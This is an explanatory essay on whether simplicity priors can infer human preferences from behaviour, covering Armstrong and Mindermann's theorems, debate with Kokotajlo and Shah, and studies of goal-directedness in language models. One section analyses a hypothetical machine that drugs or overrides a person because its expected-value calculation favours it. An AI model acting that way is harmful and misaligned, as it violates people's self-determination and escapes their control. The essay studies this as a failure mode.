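Reversing the dieter produces a believable person. The score is now 1 for buying cake and 0 for walking on, so the walker loves cake. When alone, they take the better action and buy it. When a friend is there, they take the worse action and go without, perhaps because they are shy about eating cake in company. We can call this pair the *cake lover*. The cake lover succeeds on every evening that the dieter fails, and vice versa.

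All five pairs predict the same behaviour, but a machine designed to satisfy the walker would act very differently depending on which pair it used.

| Pair | Walker's average regret per evening | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 0 | Exactly what the walker does |
| Anti-greedy | 1 | The opposite of what the walker does |
| Dieter | 0.7 | Never buy cake |
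| Cake lover | 0.3 | Always buy cake |

Reversing the reward can be plausible in other examples too. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and is deciding whether to call Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. The call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

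### The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple

A short program can convert any compatible pair of planner and reward into a degenerate one. The program first applies the planner to the reward to get the policy π. To build the indifferent pair, it combines a reward of zero with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. To build the greedy pair, it combines a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π selects with a planner that searches for the highest-scoring action. In most programming languages, that search needs only a loop and a comparison. Negating the reward and making the planner search for the lowest score gives the anti-greedy pair.

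Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to a pair's complexity. The same limit applies to the operation that turns any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R).

Let m be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. Converting that pair into the indifferent pair adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair has a complexity of at most m + c. Its complexity is also at least m, because it is compatible with π. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

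The result for reversed pairs is just as quick. Reversing (p, R) adds at most c bits, so

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Reversing the result again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so

K(p, R) ≤ K(−p, −R) + c.

The two complexities therefore differ by at most c. The true explanation of a person thus has a counterpart with the opposite goals and nearly the same complexity.

These proofs are correct, but they depend heavily on how a reasonable language is defined, and the results mean little if c is very large. A referee of the earlier draft raised a similar objection to its constant and asked for an upper limit. Python gives a rough idea of the constant's size. The conversion to the indifferent pair takes one line of about 40 characters and the reversal takes one of about 60, which is roughly 300 and 500 bits at 8 bits per character. A more compact language would need fewer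 bits. A few hundred bits is tiny compared with a full description of how a person behaves, but a simplicity prior turns even small differences in length into large differences in probability.

### Odds that no evidence can change

Under a simplicity prior, the odds between two pairs depend only on how many bits separate them:

P(p, R) / P(p′, R′) = 2^(K(p′, R′) − K(p, R)).

A gap of 5 bits gives odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and a gap of 300 bits gives odds of about 10⁹⁰ to 1. So simplicity might strongly favour one of two pairs even if, as the theorem shows, they are within a few hundred bits of each other. The theorem doesn't show which pair is favoured, or that the two are about equally probable.

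Suppose the dieter's description is 5 bits shorter than the cake lover's, and these are the only two candidates. The machine gives the dieter a probability of 97%, and the expected reward from buying cake is −32/33 + 1/33, or about −0.94, so it keeps the walker away from cake. If the cake lover's description is 5 bits shorter instead, the machine gives the cake lover a probability of 97% and buys cake every evening. Minor details of a programming language could determine which outcome occurs.

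Evidence can't correct the mistake, because the dieter and the cake lover both give probability 1 to everything the walker does. Each new evening multiplies the odds by 1/1, so they stay at 32 to 1 after any number of evenings.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with a theory in physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish this theory from general relativity. But a physicist who believed in the angels would build the same satellites, so the choice between the two theories makes no practical difference. The choice between theories of a person's preferences does matter, because a machine will try to satisfy the preferences it infers.

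A reply to that post applies the point to drugs. An observer might explain someone's coffee drinking as a mistake and conclude that the person really wants to drink less. Another observer might notice that people who try heroin tend to want more of it, and conclude that someone who never takes heroin is making a mistake. Each explanation can predict behaviour perfectly, given a suitable account of human error.

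Simplicity priors can still be good at prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes how a Bayesian who averages over hypotheses can come to predict very well without ever identifying the right one. A machine could therefore rely on a simplicity prior to imitate the walker. Problems arise when a machine uses the reward from one of the pairs for something other than prediction.

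### Whether the sensible pair is complex

The proofs so far show that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, but not that a sensible pair, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex. If a sensible pair were 300 bits simpler than every other pair, a simplicity prior would give it nearly all the probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than the minimum. A standard result that Bédard calls the chain rule helps to make this precise. Since a pair determines its policy, its complexity splits, up to a small constant, into two parts:

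K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π),

where the last term is the number of bits needed to specify the pair once one has the shortest program for the policy. For the degenerate pairs, that term is close to zero. For a sensible pair, it measures how much one has to know about the person's goals and errors beyond how they behave. The conjecture is that this takes far more than c bits.

Nobody can settle the matter by computing the complexities. Bédard proves that no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

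Armstrong and Mindermann therefore rely on indirect evidence, some of which concerns how intricate human error is. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to imply how strong the effect is for each product and each person, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because each of them gives the same regret in every situation.

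This is good evidence that sensible pairs are complex, but not that they are more complex than the policy. The effect of the digits on what people pay is behaviour, so any description of the policy already includes it. The policy doesn't include whether the effect is a mistake, but adding that might take only a few extra bits for each bias.

Their evidence about human judgement bears more directly on the conjecture. In one comparison, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. People's accounts of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people often don't notice their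 own biases. If equally informed people can watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it is a mistake, then the behaviour alone probably can't settle the question. A sensible pair would have to include some facts about whoever is judging.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full account of human error has to answer 2,000 independent yes-or-no questions that behaviour leaves open. Each set of answers takes 2,000 bits to specify, well above the Python-based estimate of about 500 bits for c. But disagreement also suggests that more than one set of answers is sensible. If 2^1,990 of the 2^2,000 possible sets are acceptable, their combined weight is 2^-10, a penalty of only 10 bits. The conjecture therefore needs acceptable accounts to be rare as well as individually complex, and cultural disagreement is weaker evidence of rarity.

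Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour. Economists can derive preferences from choices by assuming people are rational, but someone who fails at something achievable didn't necessarily want to fail. Philosophers have proposed that people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two agree, a process John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, but Armstrong and Mindermann regard all such proposals as vague and disputed.

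Failing to find a short description after a long search is only modest evidence that none exists, because short descriptions can be very hard to find. The first ten billion digits of π, for example, look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit appears. Bédard uses them to show that a sender can replace the whole list with one short formula. Someone who didn't know the formula might study the digits for a lifetime and conclude that they had no short description.

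The conjecture is plausible on balance, but much less secure than the theorems. One referee complained of strong claims with few facts to support them and noted that no human performs a task anywhere in the paper. Another at first thought the complexity assumption unjustified, then raised their score after reading the reply. (The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the conclusion by considering the hidden processes that produce behaviour.)

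Later work often repeats the result without this distinction. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an impossibility theorem showing that a learner biased towards joint simplicity will always face degenerate solutions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes it as established that simplicity is not enough in general, and turns to tasks where the reward is already known. Both are right that degenerate solutions always exist and that simplicity offers no guarantee against them. But it remains a conjecture that a simplicity prior would prefer them to a sensible account of a human being.

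### Choosing the language

Complexity depends on the programming language. But any Python program will run in another language if one first adds a Python interpreter written in that language. The interpreter has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, which doesn't matter for long enough objects.

Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, expected the constant for reasonable languages to be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that one could sensibly speak of *the* complexity of *War and Peace*. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes the passage. But two planner-reward pairs that both reproduce a whole human life may differ in complexity by only a few hundred bits, and then the choice of language can reverse which one counts as simpler.

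Artificial languages can do much worse. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million random bits. He then designs a second computer that prints this string if the program's first bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as the ordinary computer would. The string's probability rises from about 2^−1,000,000 to more than 1/2, while programs for everything else need only one extra bit.

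Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the same trick could make a sensible pair the simplest explanation of the walker. For example, someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the dieter. But the designer would already have to know that the dieter was the right explanation, and the original problem was how to find that out.

Müller tried to find a natural language by imagining computers that emulate one another at random, expecting that unnatural computers would be hard to emulate and so rarely come up. But he proved that the process never settles into stable probabilities over the set of all computers. He argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a language will also fail, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translation to and from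 some reference language, but observes that this only moves the choice to the reference language.

In prediction, a poor choice of language causes a limited number of extra errors before the data outweigh it. The effect can be worse for an agent that also chooses actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples in which AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a simplicity prior over environments, misbehaves forever because it has a bad prior and never explores enough to correct it. The bias would be even harder to remove from a machine inferring goals, because even exploration wouldn't correct it.

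Most ordinary programming languages were not designed to favour any account of the walker, and they make it easy to ignore an input, find a maximum or change a sign. We can therefore reasonably expect the theorems to hold in them with a fairly small c. It is much harder to say whether the dieter or the cake lover would be the simpler explanation.

### Counting running time

The greedy pair's program is short but inefficient. To find the best action, the greedy planner computes the reward of every action, and each computation runs the whole policy again. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones might therefore rule out such pairs.

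An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann considers two measures of this kind. Both add up the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward. One then adds the logarithm of the running time, and the other adds the running time itself. With two actions, the greedy planner runs the policy twice. This adds one bit under the logarithmic measure, and even a thousand actions would add only about 10. The increase is much larger under the other measure, where running a policy that takes a million steps a second time adds a million to the total.

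Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, because its planner does not use the reward and so takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. The greedy pair can also avoid their effect if planners can read the reward function's source code. A modified planner checks whether the reward has the form "1 if the policy selects this action, otherwise 0". If so, it runs the policy once and takes the resulting action. For any other reward, it searches as before. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs it depends on access to the source code. A different definition of a planner could forbid that access, but the indifferent pair would remain.

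Limiting only the reward's complexity would not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's would not exclude the greedy pair. People have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one could then combine two of them, using an indifferent planner in some situations and a greedy planner in the rest. For example, the planner might determine what the walker does on evenings spent alone, while the reward determines what the walker does on evenings with a friend. This combined pair divides the complexity between the planner and the reward but still contains no information about what the walker wants. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler than such a mixture, although they don't prove that it wouldn't be.

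### When the machine can change the person

Another appendix is about a machine that can influence the person it is observing. A policy covers every situation, including those in which somebody has manipulated or drugged the person. Suppose the machine can give the walker a drug that makes them buy cake every evening, and that the walker pursues their goals perfectly without the drug.

Several pairs fit the walker's behaviour both with and without the drug. The walker may be rational throughout and want cake while drugged, or may want the same things as before but be unable to pursue them because of the drug. If the drug has overridden the walker's ability to pursue their wants, giving it causes high regret, which Armstrong and Mindermann propose using to detect when a machine has overridden someone's preferences. If the walker's wants have changed, the drugged walker gets exactly what they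 want and there is no regret to detect.

Even a machine that strongly favours the right explanation may have a reason to use the drug. Suppose the walker's undrugged life is worth 0.6 per evening. On the drug, it is worth 0.595 by their original goals, but 1 if the drug really changes what they want. If the machine assigns a 2% probability to that change, it calculates an expected value of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.595, or about 0.603. This is more than 0.6, so it drugs the walker. The machine can choose among many ways of influencing people, so it can look for one that would give them a very easily satisfied goal while doing little damage to their original one.

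If a person is not perfectly rational, a machine can gain by overriding them even when it knows their reward function exactly, because it could make them pursue that reward more effectively. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot serving human preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human". They say the main gap in their formalism is that it has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination.

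## How the hidden mechanism behind behaviour changes which explanation is simplest

The walker's behaviour comes from a brain. If that brain contains something like a goal and a fallible way of pursuing it, the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might contain them too. The sensible pair would then be the simplest explanation, slightly shorter than any of the degenerate pairs, which restate the policy.

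### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo raised this possibility in a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Kokotajlo's *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy. Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis but thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given only weak reasons to reject it.

Their theorems are all consistent with it. The indifferent pair must include a program for the policy π. If the shortest such program is "apply planner p to reward R", then the indifferent pair contains that program plus an instruction to ignore the reward it receives. A search that tries shorter pairs first will find the sensible pair (p, R) before the indifferent one. If the extra instruction takes 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours the sensible pair by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1.

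Kokotajlo objected to treating "similar complexity" as "the same complexity". Anyone can add an unobtrusive twist to a theory T and get a theory T* of similar length. But T* contains both T and the twist, so a preference for simplicity still favours T. Reversing both the planner and the reward is a twist of this kind. Kokotajlo argued that if this twist made Occam's razor fail here, similar twists would make it fail in every other field.

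This works only if the sensible pair is the one without the twist, but either the dieter or the cake lover might be shorter when written out directly.

### Physical laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's main argument was an analogy with physics. A physical theory combines initial conditions C with laws L, which together produce the whole history of events E, so L(C) = E. This formula has degenerate solutions too. The universe could start as an empty void, with a law that lists everything that then happens. Or the initial conditions could already contain all of E, and the laws could do nothing. Neither solution takes much longer to describe than the simplest one, because both can use the simplest one to produce E.

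Kokotajlo concluded that Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments prove too much. The laws of physics are also complicated, and physicists have long searched for a complete theory without finding one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, accepted much of the analogy but drew a different conclusion. Shah argued that predicting what will happen doesn't require separating laws from initial conditions, or planners from rewards. The separation matters for counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if somebody had posted the launch codes online. Shah doubted that laws chosen only for brevity and fit could answer such questions. If they could, it would be because the universe really runs on simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions. Shah would be "astonished" if people really had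 a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise.

Shah also argued that there are many decompositions of similar complexity. If there are N of them, the chance that the right one is the shortest is about 1/N. This assumes that being right is unrelated to being short, an assumption Kokotajlo disputed. Shah was somewhat inclined towards Kokotajlo's view for physics with unlimited data, but thought it was plainly false for planners and rewards.

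The doubt about whether the brain contains a reward doesn't depend on that calculation, and Kokotajlo largely shared it. Kokotajlo expected better theories of the brain to describe many components that don't automatically divide into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

The hypothesis could also fail because a short program might simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants happen to write down the walker's policy in huge letters, and then copy the letters. Kokotajlo suggested that a prior that also penalises running time might suit finite minds better, since brains don't have the computing power to simulate universes. That prior would rule out this program, but the hypothesis could still fail if the walker's brain doesn't contain a reward.

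### Whether facts about bias are extra information

Armstrong replied that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. Such a pair determines both what the person does and a *bias function*, which gives the person's regret in each situation. This function is constant for the degenerate pairs.

Armstrong compared this to two zip files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture, which represents the policy. The second unpacks into the same picture and another detailed one, which represents the bias function. The second file must be larger unless the policy picture determines the bias picture.

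*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that human biases and preferences together contain more information than the full human policy. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains a great deal of information. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But this reply assumes what Kokotajlo questioned. To be complete, the rational explanation also has to specify which action people want to take in every situation. If the shortest way to specify those actions is to describe a biased planner pursuing a goal, the rational explanation is no simpler than one that includes biases.

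Kokotajlo also denied that containing more information makes something more complex. For example, a short description of a long string of 9s may contain the spelling of "digits", which the string itself doesn't. Armstrong answered that only a program's outputs matter, not its wording, so we should ask whether a short program could compute the bias function from the policy. Armstrong accepted that such a program might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that none does.

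A footnote to Armstrong's reply makes the disagreement more precise. Let B be the shortest program that generates both the policy and the bias function, and suppose n programs no longer than B generate the policy. Someone who already knows the policy could list these programs, and would then need only log₂(n) bits to identify B. If there were 1,000 programs, 10 bits would be enough.

We can also limit n. If coin tosses generate a program, each of the n programs comes up with probability at least 2^−|B|, where |B| is B's length in bits. The total probability of getting the policy is at most a constant times 2^−|A|. Therefore

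log₂(n) ≤ |B| − |A| + a constant.

If B is only 20 bits longer than A, the biases can be found with about 20 bits beyond the policy, plus the constant. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis implies that this difference in length is very small, while Armstrong's argument implies that it is large. Neither provides a way to measure it.

### Counting bits over sixty evenings

An example shows what a hidden goal can add to an explanation. Suppose the walker chooses among eight ways to spend each evening, one of which is eating cake, and an observer records sixty evenings. Specifying one of eight options takes 3 bits, so a plain table of all sixty choices takes 180 bits.

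Now suppose that a goal, such as staying healthy and seeing friends, takes 40 bits to describe, and a simple planner takes 25. Together they predict the walker's choice correctly on 90% of evenings. A correct prediction costs log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. An exception costs log₂(1/0.1) bits to flag and log₂(7) to say which of the other seven options the walker chose, about 6.1 bits in all. The average is

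0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.1 ≈ 0.75 bits per choice.

Sixty choices therefore add 45 bits to the 65 for the goal and planner, for a total of 110. The goal and planner save 2.25 bits per choice compared with the table, so the savings exceed the initial 65 bits after about 29 choices.

Most of the exceptions are evenings when the walker passes the shop hungry and buys cake. The observer adds a 15-bit clause to the planner under which the walker, when hungry and close to cake, buys it even though this works against the goal. Exceptions fall to 2% and take about 0.2 bits per choice to encode, which reduces the total to about 92 bits.

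Another observer instead adds a 15-bit clause to the goal, under which the walker enjoys cake bought on impulse when hungry. This goal predicts exactly the same choices.

| Description | Goal, planner and clauses | Sixty choices | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Goal and planner | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| With a bias towards cake | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| With a taste for impulsive cake | 80 | 12 | 92 |

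A simplicity prior favours either of the last two descriptions over the plain goal and planner by about 18 bits, or roughly 260,000 to 1, but does not favour one of the two over the other. A machine that accepted the bias explanation would steer the walker down another street, while one that accepted the taste explanation would make sure they passed the shop.

This example supports part of Kokotajlo's case. The indifferent pair would still need the 92 bits, plus a few for the rearrangement. The goal is in the description because it saves bits, but the bit count doesn't determine which clauses belong to the goal.

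More data probably wouldn't settle which explanation is simpler. If the walker also buys shoes and sends angry emails on impulse, one observer could replace several separate tastes with a general bias towards acting on impulse. But the other observer could add a general taste for acting on impulse, which would probably be about as complex.

Sometimes the lengths do differ. Kokotajlo's example is a person who says they want to help the poor but gives little, conspicuously and to ineffective causes. One theory is that they do want to help, but this needs a separate excuse for each of these facts. Another is that they want people to *think* they want to help, which explains all three. Many people would accept the second theory because it is simpler, and Kokotajlo didn't see the case as a counterexample to relying on simplicity. It is only one case, though, and a charitable observer might still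 suspect the person is disorganised.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In the *physical stance*, one predicts from physical laws and what the thing is made of.

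The intentional stance is useful for some things and not for others, as three examples in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrate. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so it's much easier to say that it wants to win.

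Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that such a description must be shorter than a complete list of the data to capture something real. Dennett's example is a set of pictures, each a row of black bars made from 900 black or white dots, with different amounts of random noise added. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions, as the observer did for the walker's evenings. The exceptions take roughly 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are wrong. At 50% they take all 900, so describing the bars only adds length, and Dennett would say that no pattern remains.

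By this standard, the walker's goal is as real as the bars. But Dennett expects the same data to have several efficient descriptions, and he counts any that is more efficient than the full list as describing a real pattern, so both the bias and the taste qualify.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, by Armstrong, distinguishes the intentional stance, which people take to predict what something will do, from the *preference stance*, which they take to find out what someone wants so that they can help them get it. The best description for prediction isn't necessarily the best for helping. Armstrong suggests that the two stances feel alike because people use the same evolved capacity for empathy to understand others' goals and to predict what they'll do. An AI without that capacity might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

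The post responded to a commenter, Veedrac, who argued that Armstrong had proved something about mathematical functions, not about physical people. A temperature scale can rise or fall as things get hotter, and neither choice is much simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argued, someone who prefers a happy life to one of agony really does prefer it, however we write that down.

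Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us. Veedrac's example is persuasive for agony, where few people would defend the reversed description. It is less helpful for the cake, where the walker likes one thing at the window and another at home. Even if both feelings are objective facts, someone still has to decide which one the machine should serve.

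### Testing whether a goal improves the prediction

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a Bayesian test. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The test gives the two explanations equal odds at the start, then compares how well a mixture of devices and a mixture of agents predict what the system does. They tried it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to their last move and what was in front of them, while each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

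| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon it could reach in 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. That balloon was hard to reach, so a simple device was unlikely to get there.

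The result also depended on whether agents could switch goals. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. For these same moves, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if agents could switch goals, and about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if they couldn't.

Which explanation is simplest also depends on what counts as a device. If a device can be any program, some devices contain planners, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising running time to sharpen the distinction between agents and devices. Their results are clear partly because they compare agents that can plan with devices that can't.

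*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a proposed goal by how much better it predicts behaviour than random guessing does. The method models an agent that pursues the goal but whose choices are as random as possible for a given level of success, then picks the level that best fits the behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

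A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because MacDermott and colleagues treat reliable failure and reliable success as equally good evidence that the outcome is no accident. They mention that one could make such scores negative, but a negative score would show only that the mouse avoids the cheese, not whether it dislikes cheese or wants it and reliably chooses wrongly.

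They also found that any fixed rule for choosing actions gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to take exactly those actions, as in the greedy pair. They avoid this by allowing only goals about outcomes they have selected, such as where the cheese ends up, so the score depends on which outcomes they think to include.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much of their ability models use when pursuing a given goal, and finds that most don't use all of it. Separating a model's willingness from its ability is similar to separating reward from planner, but here the researchers already know the goal because they set the task.

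A goal also predicts behaviour only when combined with beliefs, and behaviour doesn't determine those either. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute both at once by describing an imaginary environment in which the system's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. For example, if success doesn't depend on what the system does, any behaviour is optimal. There are usually many others.

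In this framework, even an agent's beliefs depend on its goal. An agent trying to succeed at least once should plan as if it hasn't succeeded yet, because if it has, its actions make no difference. Someone who gets no reply to an urgent message might send it again, as if sure that the first one was lost. An observer who didn't know how much was at stake might think the sender was being pessimistic.

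Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse heading for cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go there if it could eat the cheese only later. Experimenters can answer some of these questions by replacing the cheese and watching what the mouse does. But each answer leaves room for a slightly more specific goal, and somebody has to decide when to stop. Measures of goal-directedness therefore give useful evidence that *some* goal helps to explain behaviour, but much weaker evidence about which goal it is.

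### What looking inside would add

Researchers can also examine the mechanism itself. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* defines goals by the behaviour they lead to, but says that knowledge of a system's structure is probably still necessary, because it may be the only practical way to find out what the system would do in untested situations.

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers the agent's policy, meaning everything it would do. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, including how its parts connect. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

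Armstrong thinks that simplicity is very effective for choosing among the many algorithms that can produce the same behaviour, but much less effective for choosing how to label an algorithm's parts. If "beliefs" and "preferences" both feed into an "action selector", one can swap the first two labels without changing the diagram's shape. One can also reduce beliefs and preferences to parts that only pass information along and call everything else the action selector, which gives something very like the indifferent pair. This labelling takes slightly fewer bits because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and another begins.

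A commenter replied that specifying such boundaries takes very little information and often makes a description shorter overall. In hockey, for example, the teams switch ends before the second period. If a description separates what each team wants from how it plays, only the target has to change; otherwise, the play has to be described again. Armstrong doubted that the best division for shortening a description would also be the best for identifying preferences, but thought the question worth testing. The hockey example is good evidence that separating goals from skills can shorten a description when the goals change and the skills don't, but the walker's sixty evenings contain no such change.

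A complete view of a mechanism may also leave out what matters most. In *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992), scientists study two boxes joined by a wire. One button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and another button makes a green light flash. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. The scientists can trace every step inside both boxes, but can't predict which light a new string will trigger without running it through the second box. Then the builders explain that the first box sends true or false sentences in English and the second checks them against its own database. After that, anyone can make the red light flash by sending a true sentence such as "Whales don't fly".

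The labels in Dennett's story correctly predict the effect of new strings. "Bias" and "taste" predict the same choices, but they might predict different brain activity. Suppose neuroscientists found a signal that rises whenever the walker gets something they value. If it stayed flat after an impulsive purchase, that would count against the taste explanation. The neuroscientists would first have to show that the signal tracks what the walker values rather than craving or surprise.

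Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can interpret the system as having it. By this standard, if a short program could read a consistent set of goals from the walker's brain, that would be some evidence that the goals are really there. But adding a minus sign to the program would reverse every goal and make it only a few bits longer.

Beliefs may be easier to read. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad and notes that someone observing the actions often doesn't know the beliefs or desires. It also illustrates how vague beliefs can be: when someone says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom or on a flat surface.

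Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to infer a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid.

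This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, which can't be told from the moves alone. The figure should be treated with some caution, because some wrong moves will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer, at the kind of position they had read the map from, the model's choices didn't change. The map may therefore be readable there even though the model doesn't use it to choose its moves.

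They also put a useless key in some of the mazes. The model picked it up 17% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves in those mazes were towards the key. They suspect the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. One could describe this as a mistaken belief that the key will help, or as a slight liking for keys that competes with the instructions. The reconstructed maps show where the model places itself, the walls and the goal, but not whether it likes keys.

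## Models of systematic human error

Suppose an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the cake-shop walker would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano's *easy goal inference problem* is to find, from such a table, any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He still considers the problem wide open, even for someone making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

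A machine that follows the table can only imitate the walker. To do better, it has to depart from the table wherever an entry is a mistake. A more accurate model of behaviour can't identify those mistakes, because the table already predicts behaviour perfectly. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair" in inverse reinforcement learning.

Very simple error models can work in narrow settings. For example, someone driving from one place to another can be modelled as roughly rational, with a little random noise. Christiano doubts that such a model would work for someone designing a city or running a company, and thinks that a full account of human imperfection would probably be as hard to write down as a full model of human behaviour. Machine learning doesn't obviously help, because its models are normally judged by how well they predict. Christiano's best guess is that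 any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which most people don't want a machine to pursue for them.

Researchers have mostly modelled one kind of error at a time. They replace the noisily optimal planner with one that errs in a particular way, then infer the reward from behaviour as before.

### Temptation and false beliefs

People often plan to resist something and then give in when it is within reach. *Hyperbolic discounting* models this by multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the person favours the present. Suppose k = 1, the pleasure of eating cake is 6, and a regret of −10 follows one step later. At the shop window, buying the cake is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1. Three steps earlier, at the office, it is worth 6/4 − 10/5 = −0.5. The person leaves work intending to walk past the shop, but then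 buys the cake. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each extra step of delay shrinks the pleasure and the regret by the same factor.

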